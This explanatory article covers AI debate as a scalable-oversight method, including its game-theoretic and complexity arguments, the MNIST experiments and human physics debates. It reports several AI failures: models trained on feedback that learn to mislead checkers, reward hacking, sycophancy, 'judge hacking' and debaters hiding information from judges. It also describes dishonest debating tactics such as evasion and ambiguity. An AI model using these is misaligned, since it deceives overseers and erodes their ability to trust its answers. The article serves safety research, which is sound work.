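# AI debate and whether it makes honest argument the winning strategy

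## What is AI debate, and what problem is it meant to solve?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot settle alone. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, and the system that convinces the judge wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at the AI company OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that training AI systems to win debates would also train them to be honest.

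### The supervision problem

Developers shape language models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a judge scores it, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people, usually through a second model trained to imitate their ratings. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI model provides the scores. Either way, training favors whatever the judge approves. This works well as long as the judge can tell good answers from bad ones, but otherwise a wrong answer that looks right earns the same reward as a right one.

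In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how far human approval can diverge from correctness. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to check the results, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. After training, people approved the models' answers more often, by 6 to 9 percentage points on the passages and 14 on the programs, but correctness barely changed. The checkers' error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The models had learned habits such as inventing supporting evidence and writing faulty programs that passed the checkers' own simple tests, though nobody had told them to mislead anyone. The checkers would presumably have caught more of these errors with more time, but more time may not help supervisors whose model is far more capable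 than they are.

AI judges have the same weakness. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. Without an opposing debater, the model's reward kept rising while its share of correct answers fell. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Kenton and colleagues could detect it only because they had an answer key, which they kept out of the training. Open-ended research and summaries of very long documents usually have no such key, so it is hard to tell when training has started to do harm.

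These failures also occur in released products. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after the model became excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Whether human feedback makes a model more or less flattering depends on biases in the comparisons people supply, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). A model can also give misleading answers without intending to deceive. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that a system trained on human judgments might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people prefer.

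Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot evaluate unaided. Most of these methods use AI to help the supervisor. Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by considering tasks that are increasingly hard to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot demonstrate others, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot, but they can recognize success. For still harder tasks, an answer's flaws may be too subtle for a person to notice, and it would help to train a system to point them out. But the criticism might also be wrong in a way that the person cannot see, so it needs to be criticized in turn, and so on. A debate continues this exchange until a person can decide.

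### The rules of the game

The 2018 version of the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), so each tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

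The judge also needs instructions for choosing the winner. Irving and colleagues suggested rewarding whichever debater said the most useful true thing.

The running example in "AI safety via debate" is a person who wants to know where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers "Alaska", and the other, Bob, answers "Bali". The person judges the debate, and Bob is ahead at first because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge hadn't thought of this, and now Alaska looks like the better choice. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice doesn't expect anything else she could say to change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bob wins.

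The judge might have felt certain after hearing "Bali", and certain of the opposite after hearing about the passport. Each time, the judge would have been missing a relevant fact. Irving and colleagues therefore end the debate when a debater no longer expects another statement to help, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide.

Suppose Alice had responded to Bali by switching her answer from Alaska to Hawaii. Under the rules she should lose, even if Hawaii beats both other destinations, because she chose to defend Alaska and Bali was a good enough reply to it. This rule makes sense for training because a debater that loses by naming the best destination too late has a reason to name it first next time. If the judge can reliably rank any two destinations, the opening answers are enough. Alice can win only by starting with the best place, because otherwise Bob will name a better one.

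The debate also leaves out most of what somebody might say about the trip. In their retelling, Irving and Askell sketch another route the debate could have taken. The Alaska side objects that Bali is too hot, and the Bali side replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. The Alaska side says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but the Bali side points out that it is January, and Alaska loses again. If the Alaska debater is good at predicting which objection is most likely to succeed, the failure of the passport objection is evidence that the others would have failed too. A short exchange can therefore stand in for a very large number of possible ones.

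That inference depends on the skill of the debaters. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, said in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP that a single transcript supports the winner's answer only if the loser played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. If Alice forgot about passports, the judge learns little from Bob's win.

### What the judge has to decide

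Each debater earns its reward by finding flaws in the other's case, so the judge does not have to detect lies unaided. OpenAI's 2018 post announcing the method, *AI safety via debate*, compares the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury. The jurors know less than either expert but may still be able to tell which one has the better argument. When the full reasoning is too long to show, the debaters narrow their disagreement to smaller and smaller factual disputes until they reach one the judge can settle directly.

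Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the proof is wrong and names the lemma containing the first mistake. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. After some narrowing, both agree that a certain object is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. Alice still denies that the object is unique. The judge may have no idea what a functor is, but can see that Alice's position is inconsistent. Alice can't now reject one of the earlier statements, because she has already said where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and they left open whether real people can judge such arguments well.

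In AI debate, a debater needs to expose only one flaw to win, whereas competitive debaters lose points for leaving any of their opponent's arguments unanswered. The one-flaw rule allows an AI debate to stay short, since the debaters can concentrate on the most contested point and ignore the rest. Human judges may not apply the rule naturally. If Bob makes one moving argument and one weaker argument, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still side with Bob. The rule also needs adjusting when a case rests on many pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

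Debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer if both expect it to win. Most experiments instead assign one debater the wrong answer to see whether a dishonest debater can mislead the judge.

### What the verdict rewards

An answer can be correct, the debater giving it can believe it, and the judge can endorse the argument for it. These three often go together, but any of them can occur without the others. For example, Bob's claim that an expedited passport takes two weeks is correct if the passport office really works that fast. If Bob relied on an outdated web page, he may sincerely believe the claim even though it is wrong. The judge endorses Bob's argument if the judge finds it convincing, whether or not the claim is correct or Bob believes it.

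Debate directly rewards debaters only for winning the judge's endorsement. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both were honest, but rejected the idea because they had no prior definition of honesty to build into the reward. Without one, two debaters with a shared interest could agree on a consistent set of lies. Honesty therefore has to come from the competition between them. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) treat honesty as a property that the game should have at equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy. If a lie reliably invites a successful rebuttal, a debater does better by being honest.

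The weak point in this scheme is the judge. People bring prior beliefs and biases to a debate, and a debater trained to win may learn to exploit them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call this "judge hacking" in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The judge's instructions also matter. In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge ruled only on whether the final answer was correct, so a win did not show that the reasoning was sound. And because human time is expensive, developers would probably train a model to predict human verdicts and use its predictions as the reward. Any errors in that model would add another gap between what training rewards and what is true.

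Even a perfect debate would be limited by what the debaters know. Debate won't stop a robot from walking off a cliff if the robot doesn't know what a cliff is. Barnes told Filan that debate aims to extract the model's knowledge, so that the model can't keep a relevant fact from its supervisors.

### Debate for training, for checking and for discussion

Irving and colleagues designed debate primarily as a training method. During training, the verdict of each debate becomes a reward. After training, the model can simply answer questions, which amounts to stopping after step two of the game. The debaters are normally two copies of one model, which improves by competing against itself. This technique, called self-play, was used to train programs that reached superhuman strength at Go. It keeps the two sides evenly matched and gives the model a harder opponent each time it improves.

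Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both sides of a debate, using a different prompt for each. As Alice, it solved a mathematics problem, and as Bob, it criticized Alice's solution. A weaker model, which did not change during training, read the exchange and voted eight times. Each side's score was its share of the votes, so if Alice won six, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Buhl and colleagues propose continuing such training after the model enters use, because a model that was honest at the end of training might not stay honest. They limit this proposal to settings where a few mistakes can do only a little damage.

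Debate can also be used to check individual answers without any training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, propose a simple version in which one model answers, another criticizes the answer, and a weaker model decides whether to accept it. Its drawbacks are that every answer needs its own debate and the critics haven't been trained to win. Many experiments also use models that haven't been trained to debate, even when the goal is to study debate as a training method. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used existing models in place of trained debaters. They cautioned that the theoretical guarantees apply only to debaters whose training has converged, so such results are indirect evidence about training with debate.

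To measure what the opponent contributes, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues devised in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) by removing one of the debaters. A single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. A judge who always believed the adviser would therefore be right half the time. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the judge cannot trust the only expert and nobody contradicts it.

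This makes consultancy a fairly easy baseline to beat. Elasky and colleagues prefer "open consultancy", where the adviser argues for the answer it chose itself, because an adviser forced to defend an answer it would reject may argue badly. Another baseline is to have the judge answer without help. Improving on that is stronger evidence for debate, since it shows that listening to the debaters helped the judge.

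Many papers use "multi-agent debate" to mean a cooperative discussion, in which several models exchange answers and revise them to reach a better joint answer. Du and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) separates it from debate for oversight, where competing arguments help a judge assess an answer. The benefits of cooperative discussion are in doubt. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites work by Choi and colleagues in which models that discussed a question were no more accurate than models that answered separately, once the answers were combined in the same way. The experiments in *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that after three rounds of discussion, gains in accuracy were limited and the models more often all agreed on a wrong answer. These findings are weak evidence about debate for oversight, because a model in a cooperative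 discussion earns no reward for exposing another model's mistake.

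## Why would honest argument win?

The case for debate starts from what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim, which could be true for some questions and judges and false for others. If it is true, they hope for three further things:

- At every equilibrium of the game, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.
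- Self-play can find something close to such an equilibrium and stay there.
- The debaters end up about as capable as AI systems trained without any safety measures, so developers lose little by using debate.

### Honesty as an equilibrium

The kind of equilibrium described earlier is called a Nash equilibrium. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, point out that in a zero-sum game such as debate, each player's expected payoff is the same in every Nash equilibrium. If the debaters are two copies of one model and a coin toss settles who speaks first, neither has an advantage, so at equilibrium each wins half the time.

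Suppose that an honest debater beats a lying one in 70% of debates and beats another honest one in 50%. Against an honest opponent, a debater that lies in one debate out of ten wins 50% of the debates in which it is honest and 30% of those in which it lies, or 48% overall. It could raise this to 50% by never lying, so occasional lying is not an equilibrium. Constant lying by both sides is also not an equilibrium, because one liar could raise its win rate from 50% to 70% by switching to honesty.

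Honesty is therefore the equilibrium as long as lies lose more often than they win. But if lies win 55% of debates on some kind of question, training will favor lying on that kind of question.

Kovařík and Carey call a debate "truth-promoting" if the correct answer always wins when both debaters play optimally. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves a stronger result for one later protocol, where honesty is a dominant strategy. This means that honesty does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the opponent does.

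### One line of argument for the whole tree

The short exchange in the vacation example was one of many possible ones. If each debater has ten sensible things to say at every turn, a six-turn debate could go a million different ways. The judge sees only one path through this tree of arguments and replies.

One path through the debate can be enough for the judge if both debaters choose their moves well. Suppose Bob speaks last and has ten possible replies. He will pick the one that most damages Alice's case, so if it fails, the other nine would have failed too. One turn earlier, Alice picked from ten statements the one that left Bob with the weakest reply, so if Bob can still answer it, he could have answered the other nine. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier turn, back to the opening answers.

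Irving and colleagues compare debate with the game of Go. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is good. But if a second copy of AlphaZero replies with its best countermove and the two copies play on to the end, the novice can see who has the higher score. The quality of the first move depends on all the ways the game could continue, but a single game between two strong players is good evidence about it.

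For this to work in a debate, the judge has to follow the one-flaw rule. Suppose Alice's answer depends on two claims, each of those depends on two more, and so on for twenty levels. At the bottom are about a million facts, all of which must be true. If Bob had to respond to every point, or if the judge weighed Alice's good points against her bad ones, the debaters would have to discuss a large share of these facts. Under the one-flaw rule, Bob picks one of two claims to dispute at each level, so after twenty choices the judge has only one fact to check. Alice can defend whichever fact Bob reaches if they are all true, but if one is false and Bob knows where it is, he can steer the debate to it.

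Many arguments, including most proofs, are sequences of steps rather than trees. Irving and colleagues note that debaters can turn a sequence into a tree. Alice states what the first half establishes, and Bob chooses which half to examine. Each round halves the steps that remain, so a proof of a thousand steps would take about ten rounds.

### Competing advocates in economics

In 1986, long before anyone proposed AI debate, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analyzed what happens when interested parties who know the facts try to influence a decision-maker. In their model, the parties can withhold evidence but can't forge it. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize the result, all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

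When a court sets damages for a loss of $60,000, the claimant wants a high figure and the defendant wants a low one. If the court is leaning toward $40,000, the claimant has a reason to produce the missing receipts, and if it is leaning toward $80,000, the defendant has a reason to produce evidence that the claim is inflated. $60,000 is the only figure at which neither side has anything to gain from revealing more, so the court can reach the right figure without trusting either of them.

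AI debate is zero-sum, so the debaters' interests are opposed in the same way. Whenever the judge is wrong, one of the debaters benefits from correcting the mistake. In other respects, debate is harder than the economists' problem. Debaters can make false statements, many of which the judge can't check. The judge sees only a short exchange, whereas the court in the example could look at every receipt. And while a receipt is enough to prove a point, a debater may know that a claim is false and still be unable to show it.

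The rules for picking a winner may also matter more in debate than in most of economics. Auction designers, for example, can usually limit their search to rules under which everyone reports what they know, a result called the revelation principle. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) notes that the principle can fail when the truth limits what each party can do, such as when a party can present only evidence that exists.

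Kovařík and Carey studied what happens when the judge's attention is limited. In their "feature debate", the world is a long list of features, and the debaters take turns revealing one feature each. They can't lie about the features, and the judge draws the correct statistical conclusion from each one, but the judge stops listening after a fixed number of turns. If each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant features, the judge reaches the truth, because an honest debater can reveal all of them. If there is even one more relevant feature than each debater has turns, the judge can end up as wrong as possible.

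For example, suppose a judge must decide whether ten switches are all on. Each was equally likely to be on or off, and in fact all ten are on. Each debater has five turns, and both say only true things. The honest debater shows that five of the switches are on, while the dishonest one spends its turns on irrelevant facts. The judge is left with a 1 in 32 chance that the other five are all on, and so concludes with 97% confidence that the answer is no.

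A more suspicious judge would notice that the dishonest debater had five chances to point to a switch that was off and never did. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model ignores the debaters' motives, so it concludes nothing from this silence. The one-flaw rule penalizes silence. If Alice claims that all ten switches are on, Bob loses unless he can name one that is off, and the judge has to check only that switch.

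Suspicion doesn't help with every question. Suppose instead that the debaters disagree about whether the number of switches that are on is odd or even. After seeing nine of the ten switches, the judge still has no idea, because the tenth could make the number odd or even. No single switch supports either side, so the judge can't infer anything when a debater fails to mention one. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising problems that look serious, each of which takes the honest debater a turn or more to explain away, until the judge runs out of patience.

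Kovařík and Carey suggest letting debaters make binding high-level claims. Alice could say how many of the first five switches are on and how many of the last five. If her total is wrong, at least one of these numbers must be wrong, and Bob can say which. Alice then has to divide that group the same way, and after at most four divisions they are arguing about a single switch.

### From P to PSPACE

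Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require, to work out how much a judge could achieve with the help of such claims. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in "polynomial time", which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a question 100 symbols long, an algorithm whose number of steps is the square of the length needs 10,000 steps. An algorithm whose running time doubles with each extra symbol would need more than 10<sup>30</sup> steps, too many to be practical.

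The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. A judge working alone can answer these.

The class NP contains problems whose "yes" answers all have a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For instance, a timetable with no clashes for a large school may be very hard to find but is easy to check. A judge can answer such questions with the help of one adviser who supplies the proof, such as the timetable. Irving and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning on tasks like the robot's backflip, where the supervisor only has to recognize success.

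Some questions also require an opponent. Suppose Alice claims that a long logical formula has a shorter equivalent, and writes one down. The judge can't test the two formulas on every possible input, but Bob can look for an input on which they give different results, and the judge can easily check that one. Alice wins if there is a statement x she can make such that, for every reply y by Bob, the judge H decides question q in her favor, or in symbols, ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) recounts how Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer studied a version of this problem in 1972, which led them to define a hierarchy of classes above NP, with one more "there exists" or "for every" at each level. Each additional statement in a debate takes the debate up one level of this hierarchy.

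If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns, and simulating a physical system for an exponential number of steps, if the system's state at any one time has a reasonably short description.

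The theorem by Irving and colleagues states that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The proof can take the form of a game, which *Lecture Notes 7* (Bun, 2023) describes informally. Suppose a program solves the problem using 1,000 bits of memory, including what it needs to track its place. At any moment, those bits are in one of 2<sup>1000</sup> possible arrangements, or snapshots. If the same snapshot occurred twice, the program would repeat itself forever, so it must finish in fewer than 2<sup>1000</sup> steps.

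Alice claims that the program ends by answering "yes". The judge can't run it, because 2<sup>1000</sup> is a number with more than 300 digits. Instead, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice writes down the snapshot that she says occurs halfway through the run.
2. Bob challenges either the first half of the run or the second.
3. Alice writes down the snapshot halfway through the part that Bob challenged, Bob challenges one half of that, and so on.
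4. After about 1,000 rounds, they are arguing about a single step. The judge checks whether the program's rules lead from one snapshot to the next.

If the program answers "yes", Alice can write down the true snapshots and will win whichever halves Bob picks. If it doesn't, no sequence of legal steps leads from the starting snapshot to a "yes", so whatever snapshot Alice gives for the midpoint, at least one of the two halves contains an illegal step. Bob keeps choosing a half that contains one until a single illegal step is left. The judge, who has read about a million bits in total, checks only that step and sees that it is illegal.

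Debate of this kind can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with a modest amount of memory could work out who wins by going through every possible debate one at a time. This would take an enormous amount of time, but the computer would need to store only the current debate and a short record of which moves it had tried.

The mathematics behind the theorem is much older than AI debate. An ordinary nondeterministic machine, which theorists use to define NP, accepts an input if at least one of its possible choices leads to acceptance. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer added steps at which every choice has to lead to acceptance. They proved that, in polynomial time, machines that alternate between the two kinds of step can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. Fortnow described the same result as a game in which two players take turns writing down bits and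 a polynomial-time judge picks the winner. Thirteen years later, Irving and colleagues added the idea of training AI systems to be the players and having a person as the judge.

The theorem is interesting only if PSPACE is larger than P, because otherwise the judge could answer all of these questions alone. In 2023, Bun called this an open question but thought the two classes were probably different. If they were the same, P and NP would be the same too, which most computer scientists doubt.

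Some questions will be too hard to settle in a debate of any practical length. Irving and colleagues want debaters to be able to say so, but only if they argue for it. Otherwise, a debater could plead ignorance on every question, and debate would be useless. Suppose that a debate about a board game can last only 100 moves. Alice says that the game will run too long to settle the question, and then plays to delay the end while Bob tries to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that she was wrong.

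### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues give another example, in which the judge has to know only how to add and how to recognize a prime number. The question is how many primes there are up to some large number. With a limit of 16, the correct answer is six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose that Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven or the judge will notice. Bob then disputes one half, Alice divides it again, and they continue until they reach a single number. The debate might go like this:

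| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 9, 0 at 10 | 9 |

Alice has now committed herself to the claim that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 times 3, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but it had to be somewhere, and Bob could have followed it there. If she had started with the true count of six, she could have given the true count for every range, and Bob would have had no way to win.

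With a limit of 16, the judge could have checked every number. But each doubling of the limit adds only one round to the debate, so with a limit of about a trillion, the debate takes only 40 rounds and the judge still checks only one number. The debaters have a much harder job. For numbers up to 2<sup>n</sup>, the best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cited takes about 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps. If n is 200, the debate lasts 200 rounds, but Alice needs about 2<sup>100</sup> steps to find the right answer, which is far beyond any computer.

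The same halving method works for a long simulation if each step has only one possible result. If chance plays a part, a dishonest Alice could choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the overall outcome is extremely unlikely, and Bob would have no single step to point to. In principle, the debaters could fix all the random events in advance as part of the question, but Irving and colleagues doubted that real AI systems could learn to play that game and left the problem open.

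### An experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues also tested debate on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the few pixels they revealed. The researchers had already trained the judge, a neural network, to recognize digits from a few randomly chosen pixels that weren't black. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing a pixel, and neither could lie about what a pixel looked like.

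The debaters were search programs rather than trained models. Before each move, a debater tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge itself to see how each would end.

In one version of the game, the dishonest debater had to commit to a particular wrong digit at the start. In the other, it didn't have to commit to anything and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit at all. The table shows how often the judge recognized the digit from random pixels and how often the honest debater won:

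| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped in both versions, but it helped much more when the liar had to commit to one wrong digit, because the honest debater could then choose its pixels to suit that lie. The pixels that best show that a 4 isn't a 7 may be of little use for showing that it isn't a 9, and without a commitment the honest debater had to cover all the possibilities with the same two or three pixels. The chance that the liar would commit to a bad lie doesn't explain the difference. For each image, Irving and colleagues played nine games, one for each wrong digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded, so the honest debater still had to rule out every wrong digit.

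Commitment also made the order of play less important. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 68.4% of the time when it went second and 51.0% when it went first. With commitment, the figures were 86.7% and 83.8%. Kovařík and Carey later suggested treating a large gap of this kind as a warning sign that the debate is probably not tracking the truth well. The MNIST results fit that suggestion, since the gap was larger without commitment, when the judge was wrong more often.

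Lying debaters found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because debaters could reveal only pixels that weren't black. The best way to prove that a digit isn't an 8 is to show a black pixel where part of the 8 should be, and the rules didn't allow that. An honest debater can lose because it can't present the evidence it needs.

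The experiment supports a fairly narrow conclusion. The debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, so they were more like the advocates in Milgrom and Roberts's model than like AI systems arguing in words. The comparison with random pixels also doesn't show how well the judge would have done with one honest helper and no opponent.

Irving and colleagues built a website where people could play a similar game in words. Two debaters see a photo of a cat or a dog, and they can say anything they like to a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal one pixel per debate. Alice might say truthfully that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, might say it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would be more green just above or below it. Bob has to keep inventing details to fit his story until he says something Alice can disprove with her one pixel.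 The honest player usually won in informal games, but the researchers didn't run a formal experiment.

### What the argument assumes

The PSPACE theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is good enough. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take it to show that, in principle, the limits of debate come from the models and their training rather than from the judge's ability to supervise them.

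The examples above assume that debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half of Alice's argument contains the mistake. A debater with limited computing power may know that there is a mistake but be unable to find it, in which case the one-flaw rule no longer protects the judge. Learning to debate might also take up some of a model's capacity, making it worse at finding answers than a model trained another way. Irving and colleagues reply that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think anyway, and that people may not want to rely on answers that no model can explain.

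No trained model plays perfectly, so the case for honesty depends on how debaters behave close to an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters would sometimes miss an argument but wouldn't set out to mislead the judge, though they admit that this hope is "far from a solid argument". One problem is that a losing debater has a reason to gamble, because a narrow defeat is no better than a heavy one. In Go, a player who is behind may start a large and risky fight. A losing debater might similarly search for a subtle argument that everyone has overlooked, or tell a bold lie. Judges might reduce the incentive to gamble by giving scores instead of just naming a winner.

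Training might also go around in circles. Two debaters could learn to be honest and to expose lies, then gradually forget how to expose them because neither debater lies anymore. One could then start lying again and win for a while. Developers can make this less likely by having the model debate earlier versions of itself, as DeepMind did with the first version of AlphaGo, its Go program. Later versions played better without this, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explained why self-play should settle on optimal play.

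Even perfect play determines only who wins, so a debater with several good arguments for a correct answer can choose among them for reasons of its own. For example, someone arguing for Alaska as a vacation destination could pick true arguments that also make a particular airline look good. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyzed this freedom using a mathematical model in which a debater reports a series of probabilities and loses if an opponent catches it in a large enough error. The debater can shift each report slightly without risking a loss, and can use the shifts to convey information unrelated to the question. Each shift carries very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose having the opponent check for small errors that persist over many rounds. This limits the debater's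 freedom but doesn't remove it, and it gives the judge more work.

**A good enough judge.** The judge in the theorem is an algorithm that never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues argue that there must be some level of ability above which the judge no longer limits what debate can do, but they don't know whether people reach it. The prime-counting debate works because the judge can combine the counts for two ranges by adding them. Many real judgments depend on considerations that people can't combine so simply, or on concepts that the judge doesn't understand.

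Even a judge who is right about almost everything can be easy to mislead. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate mistakenly believed that 9 is prime but was right about the other fifteen numbers. Alice's claim that there are seven primes would then have won. At every stage she could put the extra prime in the range that contains 9, and if Bob disputed a different range, her count for it would be correct. A person checking numbers at random would probably never find the judge's one mistake, but a debater trained to win has a strong incentive to look for it.

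## What happens when neither debater can find the flaw in a false argument?

The case for honesty has so far relied on Bob knowing which part of Alice's argument is wrong. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI ran debates between people and found that an honest debater can be sure an argument contains a mistake without knowing where it is. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

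### Physics debates between people

In experiments that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*, two people who understood a physics problem took the place of the AI systems. One defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, before a judge who knew less physics. *Writeup* compares the judge to someone who hires a physicist and pays according to how good the answers look to a layperson, an arrangement that encourages lazy and incorrect answers. If the researchers could find rules under which human experts did best by being honest, developers could train AI systems under similar rules.

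The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little calculation but are easy to get wrong. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same.) A question about slinkies worked badly because videos showed what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could explain why.

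At first, the researchers showed transcripts of free-form debates to online crowdworkers, who tended to rush. Smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate couldn't reliably pick the right answer either. The team then aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win, the researchers changed the rules and tried again. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this. The work is better evidence about how people can cheat in a debate than about how often debate succeeds.

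### How dishonest debaters won, and the rules that stopped them

The dishonest debaters' simplest tactic was to evade questions. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater claimed not to understand the question and asked a different one. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and the debaters ended up repeating their best points.

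The researchers responded by dividing debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters support their answers with a few short claims and object to each other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or contest it. One contested objection becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Each round has only one topic, so a debater can no longer change the subject.

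This structure made another trick more effective. A dishonest debater could make several claims that were all true but together suggested something false, which left the honest debater with no false claim to attack. *Debate update*, a December 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, describes the remedy. Every round includes the extra question of whether the claims made in that round really favor one answer over the other. The honest debater can make this question the topic of the next round and explain why the claims are misleading.

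Someone also has to choose which claim the debaters examine next. If the choice alternates at random, a dishonest debater can keep returning to the same pointless question, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can settle. The researchers therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score each time that debater chose. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can choose a few times, expose it and win back the lost points. A debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no mistake to find.

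False precision was harder to spot. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to what actually happened, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano recommend a scoring rule that measures how much the outcome favors one forecast over the other. If that rule is logarithmic, the overconfident debater gains slightly when the claim is true but loses about 260 times as much when it is false. Since such claims are false one time in fifty, the overconfident debater loses on average.

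Probabilities also cause trouble when claims depend on each other. An honest debater may know that claims A and B can't both be true without knowing which is false. Giving each a 50% chance would hide the contradiction, so the debaters give the probability that B is true if A is true, which in this case is zero.

### Cross-examination

The most troublesome tactic was ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg containing a large air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but total displacement need not rise, because the air bubble no longer displaces any. If it means the ice and the air together, a rise in displacement would make the water spill over, but displacement doesn't rise. The dishonest debater could defend whichever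 step the honest debater attacked by adopting the meaning that made that step correct.

With a limit of 250 characters, the honest debater could rarely explain the switch to a judge who was already confused. The judge also couldn't punish all ambiguity, because honest debaters sometimes had to be vague too.

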